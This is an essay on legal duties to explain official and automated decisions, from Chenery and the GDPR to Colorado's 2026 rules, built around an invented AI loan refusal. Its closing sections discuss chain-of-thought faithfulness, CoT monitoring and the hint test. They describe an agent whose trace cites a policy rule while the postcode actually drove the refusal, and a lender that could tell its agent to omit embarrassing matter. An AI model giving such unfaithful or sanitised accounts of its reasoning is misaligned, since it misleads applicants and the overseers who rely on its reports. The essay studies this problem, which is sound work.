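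The usual English standard for reasons comes from a 2004 case about planning permission. Reasons can be brief and need not mention every consideration, but a reader must be able to understand what the authority concluded on the main disputed issues and why. EU and US courts take much the same view.

In the Dover case, the UK Supreme Court quashed a planning permission because gaps in the councillors' reasons left a substantial doubt about whether they had understood the issues. A developer wanted to build 521 homes in a protected landscape. The council's planning officers recommended a limit of 365 and thought landscaping would do little to hide the damage. The councillors approved all 521, saying that a lower number could make the scheme unviable and that screening would minimise the harm. They did not explain why they rejected the officers' view on either point.

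Courts do not automatically quash a decision that lacks reasons. An English court had earlier ordered a council to publish its missing reasons instead, and the Dover council asked for a similarly mild remedy. The judges refused. Three years after granting permission, the council had still not tried to write out its reasons, which suggested that they would be hard to reconstruct.

By this standard, telling the loan applicant that "the risk was too high" would not be enough. The lender could probably meet the standard by citing the twelve-month rule and the applicant's seven months in the job, if that was why it refused the loan.

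### The reasons that count

Authorities often think of better reasons for a decision after someone sues them. The leading American case on this began when managers of a utility holding company bought its preferred shares while a regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, was considering their plans to reorganise the company. They paid about $328,000 for shares that would have had a book value of about $1.16 million in the new company. The Commission found no fraud, but would not let the managers convert these shares into new stock, as other preferred shareholders could. It said it was applying principles that courts had already established for people in positions of trust.

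In *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943), the Commission had based its order on a principle that it said courts had established. The US Supreme Court's majority found that they had not. The Commission argued that its long experience with reorganisations justified the order anyway. The majority accepted that the Commission might have made a rule on that basis, but it had not done so, and a court could judge the order only on the grounds the Commission had actually used.

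Congress and lower courts get more latitude than agencies. As *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* points out, the Supreme Court regularly upholds statutes for reasons that Congress never gave, and appeal courts can uphold a lower court's judgment that rests on the wrong reason. They can do this because they have the power to decide the legal point themselves. But if an agency's order depends on a policy judgment that only the agency may make, a court that supplied the judgment would be doing the agency's job.

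The US Supreme Court applied the rule again in *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020). The government had ended a programme that protected about 700,000 people who had been brought to the United States as children from deportation. The original memorandum's only reason was that the programme was illegal. Nine months later, after courts had found fault with this explanation, a new head of the department added that the programme was legally doubtful and that there were policy reasons for ending it. The court disregarded both additions. An agency in this position can either explain its original reason more fully or make a new decision with new reasons, following the required procedure again.

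The government argued that requiring a new decision would be a useless formality. The majority replied that people need to know the reasons in time to respond to them, and that otherwise litigants and courts would have to deal with reasons that kept changing. The court objected to when the new reasons were given, so it made no difference that they came from the head of the department instead of its lawyers.

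English courts are slightly more flexible. In *R v Westminster City Council, ex parte Ermakov* (1995), a council had told a homeless man that he was intentionally homeless and given inaccurate reasons. It later tried to defend the decision with wholly different ones. The Court of Appeal refused to admit the new reasons and quashed the decision. But later evidence may clarify the stated reasons and, exceptionally, correct or add to them. 11KBW, a set of barristers' chambers, reports a ruling that gives transcription errors and accidentally omitted words as examples of acceptable corrections.

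The rule can exclude evidence that may well be true. *When a decision-maker gives retro-reasons* (UK Human Rights Blog, 2013) describes a planning case in which a council's official record gave the wrong reasons. The first judge accepted evidence of what had really happened at the meeting, but the appeal judges disregarded it and sided with the parish council that had objected.

Where no statute requires reasons, English judges decide case by case whether to accept reasons given after the decision. In *Nash v Chelsea College of Art and Design* (2001), a student appealed unsuccessfully against a mark and received the reasons some months later. The relevant factors included the delay, any inconsistency with the original reasons, and whether the later reasons reflected what the whole committee had thought at the time.

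### Adequate reasons and right decisions

In all these cases, the court could find the reasons inadequate without saying that the decision was wrong. After losing in 1943, the Securities and Exchange Commission rewrote its rationale and reached the same result, which the US Supreme Court upheld this time. According to *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026), EU courts also treat a missing or inadequate statement of reasons as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision is lawful in substance.

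This can look like a waste of time. Justice Hugo Black, dissenting in the 1943 case, thought the Commission's grounds were already clear and did not see what more words would add. He also worried that judges who are very demanding about reasons can end up controlling policy.

Suppose the public lender's letter in the loan case had given only one reason, that it could not verify the applicant's employment. The applicant proves that the employer moved offices, and the lender replies that its twelve-month rule would have justified the refusal anyway. Under *Chenery*, a court would set the refusal aside, even though the rule is real and the applicant did break it. The lender could then refuse again because of the rule. But the applicant could still benefit, because they now know what the obstacle is and will have been in the job long enough if the new decision takes more than five months.

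### What official reasons are for

Most judges and commentators justify these duties by their effects. Reasons help people decide whether to sue, and help courts and politicians check officials. Mashaw thinks this justification leaves out something more basic. If reasons were only a tool for court review, officials would not owe them where no court could review the decision, which is often where officials have the most freedom to be arbitrary.

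Mashaw's alternative is based on democracy. Voters have little control over most administrative decisions, because elected politicians leave so much to officials' discretion. People can still accept a decision they dislike if they can see it as a reasonable attempt to serve a shared purpose, which requires the official to give reasons. An authority that gives none treats people as objects of the law. Mashaw therefore regards the right to reasons as fundamental, but would not have courts enforce all of it. Ombudsmen and internal codes of conduct could also help protect it.

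AI also weakens an assumption behind this argument. Following the sociologist Max Weber, Mashaw holds that people accept bureaucratic power because they believe officials use specialised knowledge, and that officials' explanations are the only evidence of this. It used to be hard to write a good explanation of a refusal without reading the file. A language model can write one for any outcome in seconds, so a well-argued explanation is now much weaker evidence that anybody competent considered the case.

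Frederick Schauer's article "Giving Reasons" (1995) argues that a reason is normally more general than the decision it supports. If the lender says it refused the applicant because seven months in a job is too short after a late payment, it implies that it would refuse other people in the same position. Giving the reason therefore commits the lender to some extent, and another applicant can hold it to that commitment. This may be partly why officials prefer not to give reasons.

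*Resource Allocation and the Duty to Give Reasons* (Stanton-Ife, 2006) argues that Schauer overstates what giving a reason commits someone to. That seems right if the commitment is strict. The lender could approve somebody else with seven months in the job and large savings without contradicting itself, because one consideration can outweigh another. But it would then owe the first applicant an explanation of the difference. A language model does not take on even this weaker commitment by writing a sentence in one trace. By default it has no record of that sentence when it handles the next file, so the lender has to make later decisions consistent.

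### When courts excuse silence

English judges have sometimes let authorities withhold their reasons, most famously in the Child B case of 1995. A health authority in Cambridge had refused to pay for further treatment for a ten-year-old girl with leukaemia. Chemotherapy would have cost £15,000 and, if it worked, a second bone-marrow transplant would have cost another £60,000. According to The Independent, Mr Justice Laws held that when a child's life might be saved, however slim the chance, the authority must "do more than toll the bell of tight resources". He wanted it to explain its priorities and ordered it to reconsider.

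The Court of Appeal reversed this on the same day. In *Regina v Cambridge Health Authority ex parte B*, Sir Thomas Bingham said that health authorities cannot buy all the treatment or equipment they would like, and have to make agonising judgments about how to spend a limited budget. He said that courts could not make those judgments, and that it was unfair to criticise the authority for not setting them out in court.

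The first of these points does not show that the authority should have been excused from explaining itself. A court can require an authority to explain its priorities without choosing them, just as the American judges in *Chenery* required the Commission to rely on its own policy judgment without making that judgment for it. The practical worry is more serious. Once an authority publishes its reasons, lawyers can attack every sentence, and officials may spend their time writing defensible letters.

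Stanton-Ife also examines the English judges' idea that some value judgments are "inexpressible" and that this is a strong reason against requiring reasons for them. He concludes that the nature of reason-giving does not rule out a duty to explain even life-and-death decisions about resources, and that respect for citizens supports such a duty. But he concedes that legalism could seriously hamper health authorities, and he leaves it to judges and lawyers to avoid that.

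Neither excuse would help the public lender much. Refusing a small loan under a written policy is not an agonising choice between patients. The lender would also struggle to call its agent's judgment inexpressible, since the agent has just written several sentences about it, though those sentences may not be accurate.

### Secret algorithms in court

Two American cases concerned officials who relied on software that nobody outside the supplier could inspect. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), a Wisconsin judge had sentenced Eric Loomis to six years in prison after considering his score from COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates the risk of reoffending. The supplier kept secret how the program weighted its factors. The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence because Loomis could check the questionnaire answers and public records behind his score, and because the judge had independent reasons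 for the sentence. The court required that judges in future receive written warnings about the program's limits, and it barred them from treating the score as the deciding factor.

By contrast, a federal judge in *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017) allowed teachers' due-process claim to go to trial. The district rated teachers with software that estimated their effect on pupils' test scores, and could dismiss those who scored badly. The supplier kept the method secret, so the teachers could not check their scores. The district also acknowledged that correcting one teacher's data would mean rerunning the analysis for the whole district, which might change everyone else's scores. The judge said the supplier could keep its trade secrets, but if the secrecy made fair dismissals impossible, the district would have to stop basing dismissals on the scores.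 The parties settled before a final ruling.

The cases seem to differ in whether a person gave reasons that could stand without the software. The judge who sentenced Loomis did, though it is hard to know how much the score influenced the rest of the reasoning. The Houston scores alone could end a career. The hypothetical refusal is closer to Houston, because no employee looked at the file and the decision rested entirely on the agent's output. A public lender could not rely on *Loomis* unless someone considered the application and could defend the refusal without the agent.

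### The trace as an official record

The trace's one clear advantage as a record of the lender's reasons is that the model wrote it before the refusal. But public law requires the authority's reasons, and it is doubtful whether the trace contains them.

In English planning law, when councillors follow their officers' recommendation, courts normally infer that they did so for the reasons in the officers' report. If an employee at the public lender had read the trace and approved the refusal without comment, a court might similarly infer that the employee adopted the reasons in the trace. In the invented case nobody read the trace, so nobody could have adopted its reasoning. The lender could declare in advance that it adopts whatever its agent writes, but it would then be officially refusing people partly because of their postcodes and because of a suspected forgery that the agent was unsure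 about.

The lender might instead argue that the trace is deliberation and keep it private. American courts do not normally question officials about their thinking if they gave proper reasons at the time, unless there is evidence of bad faith. Agencies can also withhold many internal drafts and recommendations, partly so that staff can advise them frankly. A model has no career to protect, so the need for frank advice is a weaker reason to withhold a trace than an employee's notes. The protection from questioning also depends on officials having given adequate reasons. Mashaw describes a 1971 case in which a transport secretary approved a highway route without giving reasons. The Supreme Court sent the case back for an inquiry in which officials might have to testify. Nobody at the lender could testify about why the agent refused the loan, so the trace might be the best evidence available.

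It therefore seems most sensible to treat the trace as evidence about the decision, like the minutes of a meeting, and to require the lender to keep it. Under *Ermakov*, the lender could not use it to replace the reasons in its letter. But the applicant should still be able to use it to argue that the letter left out the postcode, because the rule is meant to stop authorities from adding reasons later to defend their decisions. The trace's weight as evidence would depend on how faithfully it reflects the way the decision was made. Under a rule like Article 41, the applicant could also ask to see it as part of their file, subject to business secrecy and other people's confidentiality.

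Treating the trace as a formal record might also change its contents. Brandes cites a survey by Chappidi and colleagues of 100 practitioners on record-keeping for accountability. Most of those who noticed changes in their organisations thought the changes were positive, but some described colleagues adjusting the timing and content of records, or falsifying them. A lender that expects courts to read its traces could instruct its agent to leave out anything embarrassing.

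### A refusal letter by another model

If a second model wrote the public lender's refusal letter, the letter's legal standing would depend on when the model wrote it and what information the model had.

| When and from what the second model writes | How a court would probably treat the letter |
| --- | --- |
| Before the refusal goes out, from the trace and the policy | As the lender's official reasons, which the trace could show to be incomplete |
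| Before the refusal goes out, from the application and the outcome only | As the lender's official reasons, although nothing connects them to what the agent did |
| After a complaint, putting the original reason more clearly | As an acceptable elaboration |
| After a complaint, adding a new reason | As an after-the-fact reason that cannot save the refusal, unless the lender decides again |

The second row is a problem for the existing rules. Courts look at timing because it is a good way to catch invented reasons when people make the decisions. An official who explains a refusal the same day usually knows why they refused, while a lawyer who writes a defence nine months later is looking for whatever will win. But a model that sees only the application and the outcome can invent a reason within seconds of the decision. If that reason is sent with the refusal, it passes the timing test, even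 though it is the kind of rationalisation the test is meant to exclude.

Checking the letter more closely would not solve this. Brandes built a set of automatic checks for decision records and found that a false record could pass all of them, because a record's truth depends on something outside it. A court would need to know what the second model had seen, and ideally whether the agent's decision changed when the stated reason was removed.

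The *Chenery* rule also protects the agency's role as the body that must make the judgment. The model that writes the letter did not make the decision, and the lender never gave it the authority to. If the letter cites the twelve-month rule when the agent refused the loan because of the postcode, nobody with authority has refused the loan under that rule.

The public lender could avoid much of this by deciding its reasons before it refuses an application. Its software could check every application against the written policy and allow an automatic refusal only when a specific rule required one. The refusal letter would then state that rule and the facts that triggered it. For any other refusal, an employee would have to decide and sign the reasons.

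## What explanation laws require of automated decisions

Europe and the United States have laws on automated decisions and on credit that bind both private companies and public bodies. These laws apply under different conditions, so the law in one place can require three reasons for a refusal, while the law in another requires an account of the data used for the same refusal.

### The right in the General Data Protection Regulation

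The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) governs the use of personal data, including in decisions about people. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has a legal or similarly significant effect on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. A company relying on contract or consent must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Recital 71, part of the regulation's preamble, gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example of a decision covered by the right. The invented refusal closely matches that example because no employee looked at the file.

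Articles 13 and 14 require the lender to tell people about such decisions and give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" when it obtains their data, and Article 15 requires the same whenever they ask. The lender normally has one month to answer a request and can extend this by two months in difficult cases. Data protection authorities enforce these duties and can impose fines, and the applicant can also go to court. But the GDPR does not require the lender to put its reasons in the refusal letter, so an applicant who doesn't know they can ask may never get any.

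The lender could also avoid much of this by having an employee with the power to change the outcome really consider the file. The decision would then not be solely automated, and the lender would no longer clearly owe the applicant an explanation of the logic behind it.

For years, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR contains a right to an explanation. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist*, argued that it does not. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation of a decision already reached, and recitals are not binding by themselves. Articles 13 and 14 apply before a decision is made, so they can only require general information. Article 15 repeats their wording and, on this view, should mean the same thing. The loan applicant could then learn how the lender's system works in general, but not why it refused them.

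Selbst and Powles replied the same year, in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, that the information has to be meaningful to the person who receives it. Someone with a right to contest a decision needs enough information to do so. They also doubted that one can separate an explanation of a system from an explanation of its decisions. If a scoring model always gives the same data the same score, a person who knows the model and their own data can work out their score. This argument is weaker for a language-model agent, which can give different answers to the same file.

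The EU's Court of Justice first had to decide who makes an automated decision when two companies are involved. In the *SCHUFA* case (2023), a lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it a low score for her. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but kept the weight of each factor secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, SCHUFA would have had no duty to explain the score, and the lender could not have explained a calculation it had never seen. Metikoš (2025), in *A Procedural Sedative*, credits the ruling with closing a glaring loophole.

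### A phone contract for ten euros a month

The dispute about explanations that reached the court began in Austria, when a mobile phone operator refused to enter into or extend a 10-euro-a-month contract with a customer, whom the court calls CK. The operator relied on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which rated her as not creditworthy enough.

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) recounts that CK then complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the assessment. The company went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from having to tell her more. In October 2019 an Austrian federal court found that the company had broken the GDPR by telling CK little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". That decision became final, but the company told CK nothing more. The City of Vienna,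 which was supposed to enforce the decision, thought the company had already done enough.

CK then sued the city. The Vienna court found clear signs that the company's information was wrong, because it said CK had very good credit while the actual assessment had treated her as unable to pay 10 euros a month. An expert appointed by the court listed what she would need: her data, the mathematical formula, the value the formula gave her on each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores calculated by the same rule over the six months before and after hers, so that she could check the answers. The court asked the EU's top court whether the GDPR required all this.

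The CJEU largely agreed with Selbst and Powles on the main question. It held that Article 15 provides "a genuine right to an explanation" of both how the decision-making mechanism works and its result. The right is mainly meant to let people express their point of view and contest the decision, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. The company must explain the "procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data, and may not refuse because the process is complex.

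However, CK did not get the expert's list. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, and the court held that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. It suggested that the Vienna court might accept an explanation of how much the result would have changed with different data.

The invented lender could try to meet this standard with one counterfactual explanation, that the agent would have approved the loan after twelve months in the job. This might be true but incomplete, since a different postcode might also have led to approval. The court also required that the applicant be able to understand which of their data the lender used, and the CJEU's press release on the case, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "how they have been used". If the agent used the postcode, a lender that left it out would probably break the law. The applicant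 might learn about the postcode without seeing the trace.

### Trade secrets before an authority or court

Austrian law normally denied people access to their data if this would reveal a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR does not allow such a rule, because the competing interests must be weighed in each case. A company that thinks an explanation would expose a trade secret or another person's data must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see.

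So the lender can't refuse the loan applicant's request for the trace just by calling it secret. If the applicant is entitled to something in the trace, an authority or a judge has to read it before refusing to pass it on. They might find that the lender's instructions to the agent reveal something of commercial value but the sentence about the postcode doesn't.

Metikoš argues that the ruling still risks turning explanations into a "procedural sedative", which calms people without helping them hold anyone to account. The court does not require companies to disclose formulas or other technical material, so the company writes and selects the explanation, and it has an interest in not exposing its own mistakes. For some models, explanation methods can also produce contradictory accounts of the same model. Metikoš concludes that the right to an explanation does not include a right to an accurate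 one.

This last claim seems too strong as a reading of the judgment. A company that describes a procedure it did not apply has not explained the procedure "actually applied". The CJEU said that if CK's real profile differed from the one she was sent, the company would have to explain the real one. But the criticism is right about verification. CK could see that something was wrong because her good score contradicted the refusal, while the loan applicant might have no such clue.

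Metikoš also expects companies to use the trade-secret procedure to cause delay, since authorities and courts are already overloaded. CK's case supports this. The CJEU's judgment came more than five years after the final Austrian decision, and it left the Austrian court to decide the dispute. Few people would pursue a refused phone contract or a refused loan of 8,000 euros for that long.

The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Its version of Article 22 would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. Another change would let companies refuse access requests that abuse the right of access for purposes other than data protection. A lender might use this change to resist an applicant who wanted evidence for a discrimination claim. The proposal would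 keep the phrase about "the logic involved", so the 2025 judgment would still matter. The changes will take effect only if the European Parliament and the member states' governments adopt them.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*, gives people a right to an explanation of decisions that a deployer takes on the basis of output from a high-risk AI system. It applies to nearly all the uses that the Act's Annex III lists as high-risk, including assessing a person's creditworthiness. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must think it has harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights. The deployer must then give them "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision, but the article sets no deadline.

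Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a decision is not solely automated. If the lender had an employee sign every refusal the agent recommended, it might avoid the GDPR's rules on automated decisions but would still fall under Article 86. However, Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, and since the 2025 judgment, the GDPR has provided much of it for fully automated refusals.

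The right's start date is less clear. It seems that nobody can rely on Article 86 before 2 December 2027, though no court has settled the point. The EU originally set 2 August 2026 as the date for both Article 86 and the rules on Annex III systems, then postponed the Annex III rules to 2 December 2027. The right depends on a system being high-risk, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk are among those the EU postponed. One could still argue that Article 86 has applied since August 2026, because it is in a different chapter from the Annex III rules and its wording has not changed.

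Metikoš hopes that judges will eventually read Article 86 as requiring deployers to use models simple enough to explain reliably, and to give critical outsiders as much access as possible. Metikoš admits this would be a very generous reading. A deployer can describe an AI system's role and the main elements of a decision in a few sentences, even if the model is opaque.

The EU's Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, which on Górski's reading replaces Article 86 for consumer loans, is more useful to the applicant. Under national laws that had to apply from 20 November 2026, consumers can ask for human intervention when a lender uses automated processing of personal data to assess their creditworthiness. This includes a clear explanation of the assessment and its logic, a chance to respond, and a review of the decision. The lender must also tell a refused applicant, such as the one in the invented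 case, that it used automated processing and how to contest the result.

### Specific reasons for refused credit in the United States

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s, whether a person or a computer made the decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, normally gives a lender 30 days from receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. A lender that refuses must either state its specific principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. It can't simply say that the applicant failed its internal standards or did not reach the required score. The official interpretation says that listing more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

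The CFPB issued two circulars on how this applies to AI. In 2022, it stated that a lender may not use a complex algorithm that prevents it from giving specific and accurate reasons for its decisions. In 2023, it warned lenders against picking the nearest phrase from the sample form. For example, a lender that cut someone's credit limit because of their purchases would probably need to say more than "purchasing history".

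The CFPB withdrew both circulars in May 2025, but the regulation did not change. A lender must still give its specific principal reasons, and the official interpretation still requires those to be the factors it used. The withdrawal removed the bureau's clearest statement that using an opaque model does not excuse a lender from this duty, which may encourage some lenders to test how little they can disclose. Federal agencies enforce the duty, and applicants can sue for damages.

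If the invented lender were American, its three reason codes might satisfy the law. It would also have to disclose the postcode if that was a principal reason for the decision, but an applicant who received only the three codes would have little cause to doubt them.

### Colorado's 30-day explanation

Colorado has gone further with a law about automated decisions in general. Senate Bill 26-189, signed on 14 May 2026, replaces a 2024 law on AI discrimination that never took effect. The act covers technology that materially influences decisions about education, work, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential public services, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026). From 1 January 2027, a deployer will have 30 days after an adverse decision to describe the technology's role in plain language.

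People can also ask to see and correct their data and to have a person reconsider the decision. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), as the Senate amended it on 6 May, requires the reviewer to look at the available primary evidence and not default to the system's output. The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the principal factors behind that output, but need not be given the source code or model weights. This version does not cover fraud-prevention activities, so the invented lender could argue that it need not disclose its doubt about the employer's letter.

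The legislature left the contents of the explanation largely to the attorney general. The Colorado Department of Law's August draft, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), requires the deployer to state the principal reasons accurately and specifically. A deployer could cite "credit score and length of employment" but not "internal standards or policies." If the system inferred something about the person, the deployer must identify the inference and the data behind it. In one example, an employer rejects a job applicant because its system inferred their socioeconomic status from their employment history and location. The employer must tell the applicant this. If a decision depended on missing information, the deployer must explain what information it would have needed.

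Under the Colorado Department of Law's August draft, a deployer also breaks the law if it can't explain how the technology influenced the decision or used the person's data. This brings back roughly what the CFPB's first circular had required of lenders and applies it to a wider range of decisions.

However, the stricter rules on content would not apply to most refused loans. The Colorado Department of Law discusses a very similar case, in which a creditor uses covered technology to refuse a personal loan. If the creditor sends the federal notice, it only has to add an explanation of the applicant's rights and details of how to find out about the system and its data. But a bank that sends someone's overdue card debt to collections, and doesn't have to send a federal notice, must disclose that it inferred their likelihood of paying partly from where they live. The draft would therefore require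 a bank to say more about inferences from location when it collects a debt than when it refuses a loan. AFSA (2026), an association of consumer lenders, welcomed the standards for when a federal notice is enough.

### The fight over Colorado's rules

The attorney general's office published a revised draft on 6 October and held a hearing on 26 October. Its page *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* states that the office must adopt final rules before 1 January 2027, so the details may still change.

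The US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, thinks the revised draft asks for too much. Its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) object to a presumption that technology influenced a decision when the output is about the person, the decision-maker reviewed it, and it matches the outcome. The Chamber argues that this confuses correlation with causation and penalises accurate tools, because a trained reviewer may independently reach the same conclusion as the software. It would look instead at the reviewer's authority, understanding and independent work.

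By contrast, the privacy advocacy group EPIC, the Consumer Federation of America and the children's advocacy group Fairplay jointly told the attorney general that deployers could use parts of the draft to evade responsibility. At the hearing, EPIC's lawyer Kara Williams said many of the rules would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility" for harm.

The presumption shows why both sides can worry about the same text. Fisher Phillips' *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions*, a law firm's commentary on the draft rules, suggests that the presumption would apply to a recruiter who looks at a ranked list and hires from the top. A rejected candidate can't tell whether the recruiter read every CV carefully or none of them, but the employer can, because it knows how long the recruiter spent and what they looked at. It therefore seems reasonable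 to presume influence and let the employer rebut it. As Crenshaw acknowledges, the revised draft allows this if, for example, the reviewer independently considered substantial information. But easy rebuttals would justify EPIC's fear, because an employer could document an independent review that barely took place.

The Chamber also wants the rules to exclude tools that only apply cut-offs set by people, arguing that such tools exercise no discretion. Excluding them would be a pity, because decisions under a fixed cut-off, such as the lender's twelve-month rule, are the easiest to explain.

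The Chamber's complaint about data sources is stronger. The revised draft requires deployers to name their sources and presumes that they know where their suppliers' data came from. Crenshaw calls this unworkable for companies with many suppliers and proposes naming only categories, such as "public records". But a category would be little help to the loan applicant, who needs to know which credit agency recorded a late payment before correcting it. The Chamber's fallback proposal, which would require deployers to name only the source that gave them the data directly, might be a fair compromise.

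Compliance would also have to start soon after the final rules appear. The attorney general's office has said it will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations", but Crenshaw wants at least twelve months, a grace period or staged deadlines, since a statement about enforcement priorities does not bind anyone later. Only the attorney general can enforce the act, which gives applicants no new right to sue. Until 2030, deployers will get 60 days to fix any violation that can be fixed. In practice, refused borrowers may have more to fear from nobody acting on a single bad letter than from Colorado punishing honest lenders too harshly.

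A lawsuit by xAI, the developer of the Grok models, adds some uncertainty. xAI sued over the 2024 law in April 2026, and Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape* reports that the attorney general, Phil Weiser, then agreed not to enforce that law over the summer, while the new one was pending. In October, *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) described the litigation as continuing and enforcement as suspended. But the case is against the old law, so it does not by itself stop the new act. On 20 November, *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date.

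### California's access right

California's rules take effect on the same day but cover fewer decisions. As Zweifel-Keegan explains, they apply only to businesses that meet one of three tests, such as handling the personal information of at least 100,000 consumers or households a year. The technology must also replace human decision-making. A company falls outside the rules if a reviewer knows how to interpret the output, analyses it and other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado has no size threshold and covers technology that assists a human decision-maker if it materially influences the result.

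Where the rules do apply, people learn more in advance. The business must describe the kinds of information that affect the output, the role of any human, and what happens to people who opt out. Afterwards, people can ask how the system processed their information, what output it produced and how the business used that output. The business must normally either let them opt out or let them appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. Californian privacy law usually gives a business 45 days to answer an access request, and the business can extend the deadline once. The business does not have to reveal trade secrets. The state's privacy agency and attorney general enforce the rules.

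The invented applicant might still get little from these rules. California's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and this includes much of what a lender collects for a personal loan. The rules list lending among the decisions they cover, but a Californian borrower would often have to rely on the federal refusal notice.

### Whether any of these laws reaches the trace

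None of these laws mentions reasoning traces, so an applicant who wants one has to rely on their broader terms. The GDPR's right to an explanation is unlikely to get them one. The CJEU held that a detailed description of every step is not a sufficient explanation, so a lender can't comply by sending only a trace of many pages. The invented trace is only a few lines long and quite readable, but the lender would still have to show that it reflects what the agent did.

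The right to a copy of one's personal data may be more useful. The CJEU treated CK's credit profile as something she could obtain this way, even though the company had generated it. The invented trace also contains statements about the applicant, including the suspicion of forgery. In *Nowak* (2017), the CJEU held that an examiner's comments on a candidate's answers were the candidate's personal data because they expressed an opinion about the candidate's performance. The lender could cite *YS* (2014) in reply. In that case, people seeking residence permits in the Netherlands had asked for an internal document containing an official's legal analysis. The court held that they could get the facts about them in the document but the analysis was not their personal data.

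A trace mixes judgments about the applicant or their circumstances with steps that apply the lender's policy. The applicant seems to have a good claim to the judgments, such as "forged?" and the remark about a high-default area. Their claim to the policy steps is weaker. The lender could also send extracts instead of the whole text, and could ask an authority or court to consider any trade secrets.

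Colorado's revised draft treats a system's "final rank, score, classification, recommendation, prediction" and similar inferences as personal data that people can request. Crenshaw objects that scores could help people reverse-engineer a model. The word "final" suggests that the draft covers results and not the text a model writes before reaching them. The August draft came closer to covering a model's reasoning. In its section on developers, the Colorado Department of Law wrote that developers should, where appropriate, give deployers instructions for determining "the reasoning and primary factors" behind an output. A developer could provide these instructions without releasing reasoning traces, and the information would go to the deployer, such as a lender, rather than to the applicant.

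The table shows how each law would apply to the invented refusal. For the American laws, the refusal is the same, but the borrower is in the United States.

| Law | What the refused applicant would get | By when | Would it include the trace? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR | On request, the procedure actually applied and the data used, which should reveal the postcode | Normally one month | Not as an explanation, but perhaps in part as personal data |
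| Consumer Credit Directive | Notice of the automated assessment and, on request, an explanation and human review | No fixed period for the explanation | No |
| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, the system's role and the main elements of the decision, if other EU law does not already provide this | No fixed period; probably not before 2 December 2027 | No |
| Regulation B | The principal reasons, or notice of the right to ask for them | 30 days after a complete application | No |
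| Colorado (August draft) | The federal reasons, access to details of the system and its data sources, and a chance of human review | 30 days after the decision, from 1 January 2027 | No, though the developer may have to help the lender determine the reasoning |
| California | On request, how the system used the data and what it produced, unless the federal privacy exemption applies | Normally 45 days, from 1 January 2027 | Probably not, unless a court counts the trace as part of the output |

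## Whether a reasoning trace shows how the decision was made

Even with the trace, the applicant in the invented case would not know which factors led to the refusal. The trace could include a factor that made no difference or omit one that did. Reading it more carefully would not show which factors mattered, so researchers change what a model sees or writes and check whether its answer changes.

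### Faithful, plausible and correct reasoning

Faithfulness is the degree to which stated reasoning reflects what produced the output. A faithful trace mentions the factors that mattered most and does not attribute the decision to factors that didn't matter. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a full account of every influence would amount to copying out the model's entire computation. They ask only for the key factors, and concede that this notion is vague.

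A trace is plausible if readers find it convincing, and a decision is correct if it follows from the facts and the relevant standard. Neither guarantees that the trace is faithful. Suppose the agent refused the loan because of the postcode but wrote only that the policy requires twelve months in the job after a late payment. The reasoning is plausible and the refusal is correct under the policy, but the trace is unfaithful. Now suppose the agent misread seven months as seven weeks, refused for that reason and said so in the trace. This trace is faithful despite the mistake, and the applicant could use it to get the mistake corrected.

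### The hint test

The best-known way to measure faithfulness has four steps:

1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question with a hint that points to a different option, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is C.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option.
4. Count how many of the traces in those cases acknowledge the hint.

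Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, compares this to slipping a student a note with the answer before an exam and then checking whether the student mentions the note. The result is a ratio:

Faithfulness rate = switched answers whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all answers that switched to the hinted option

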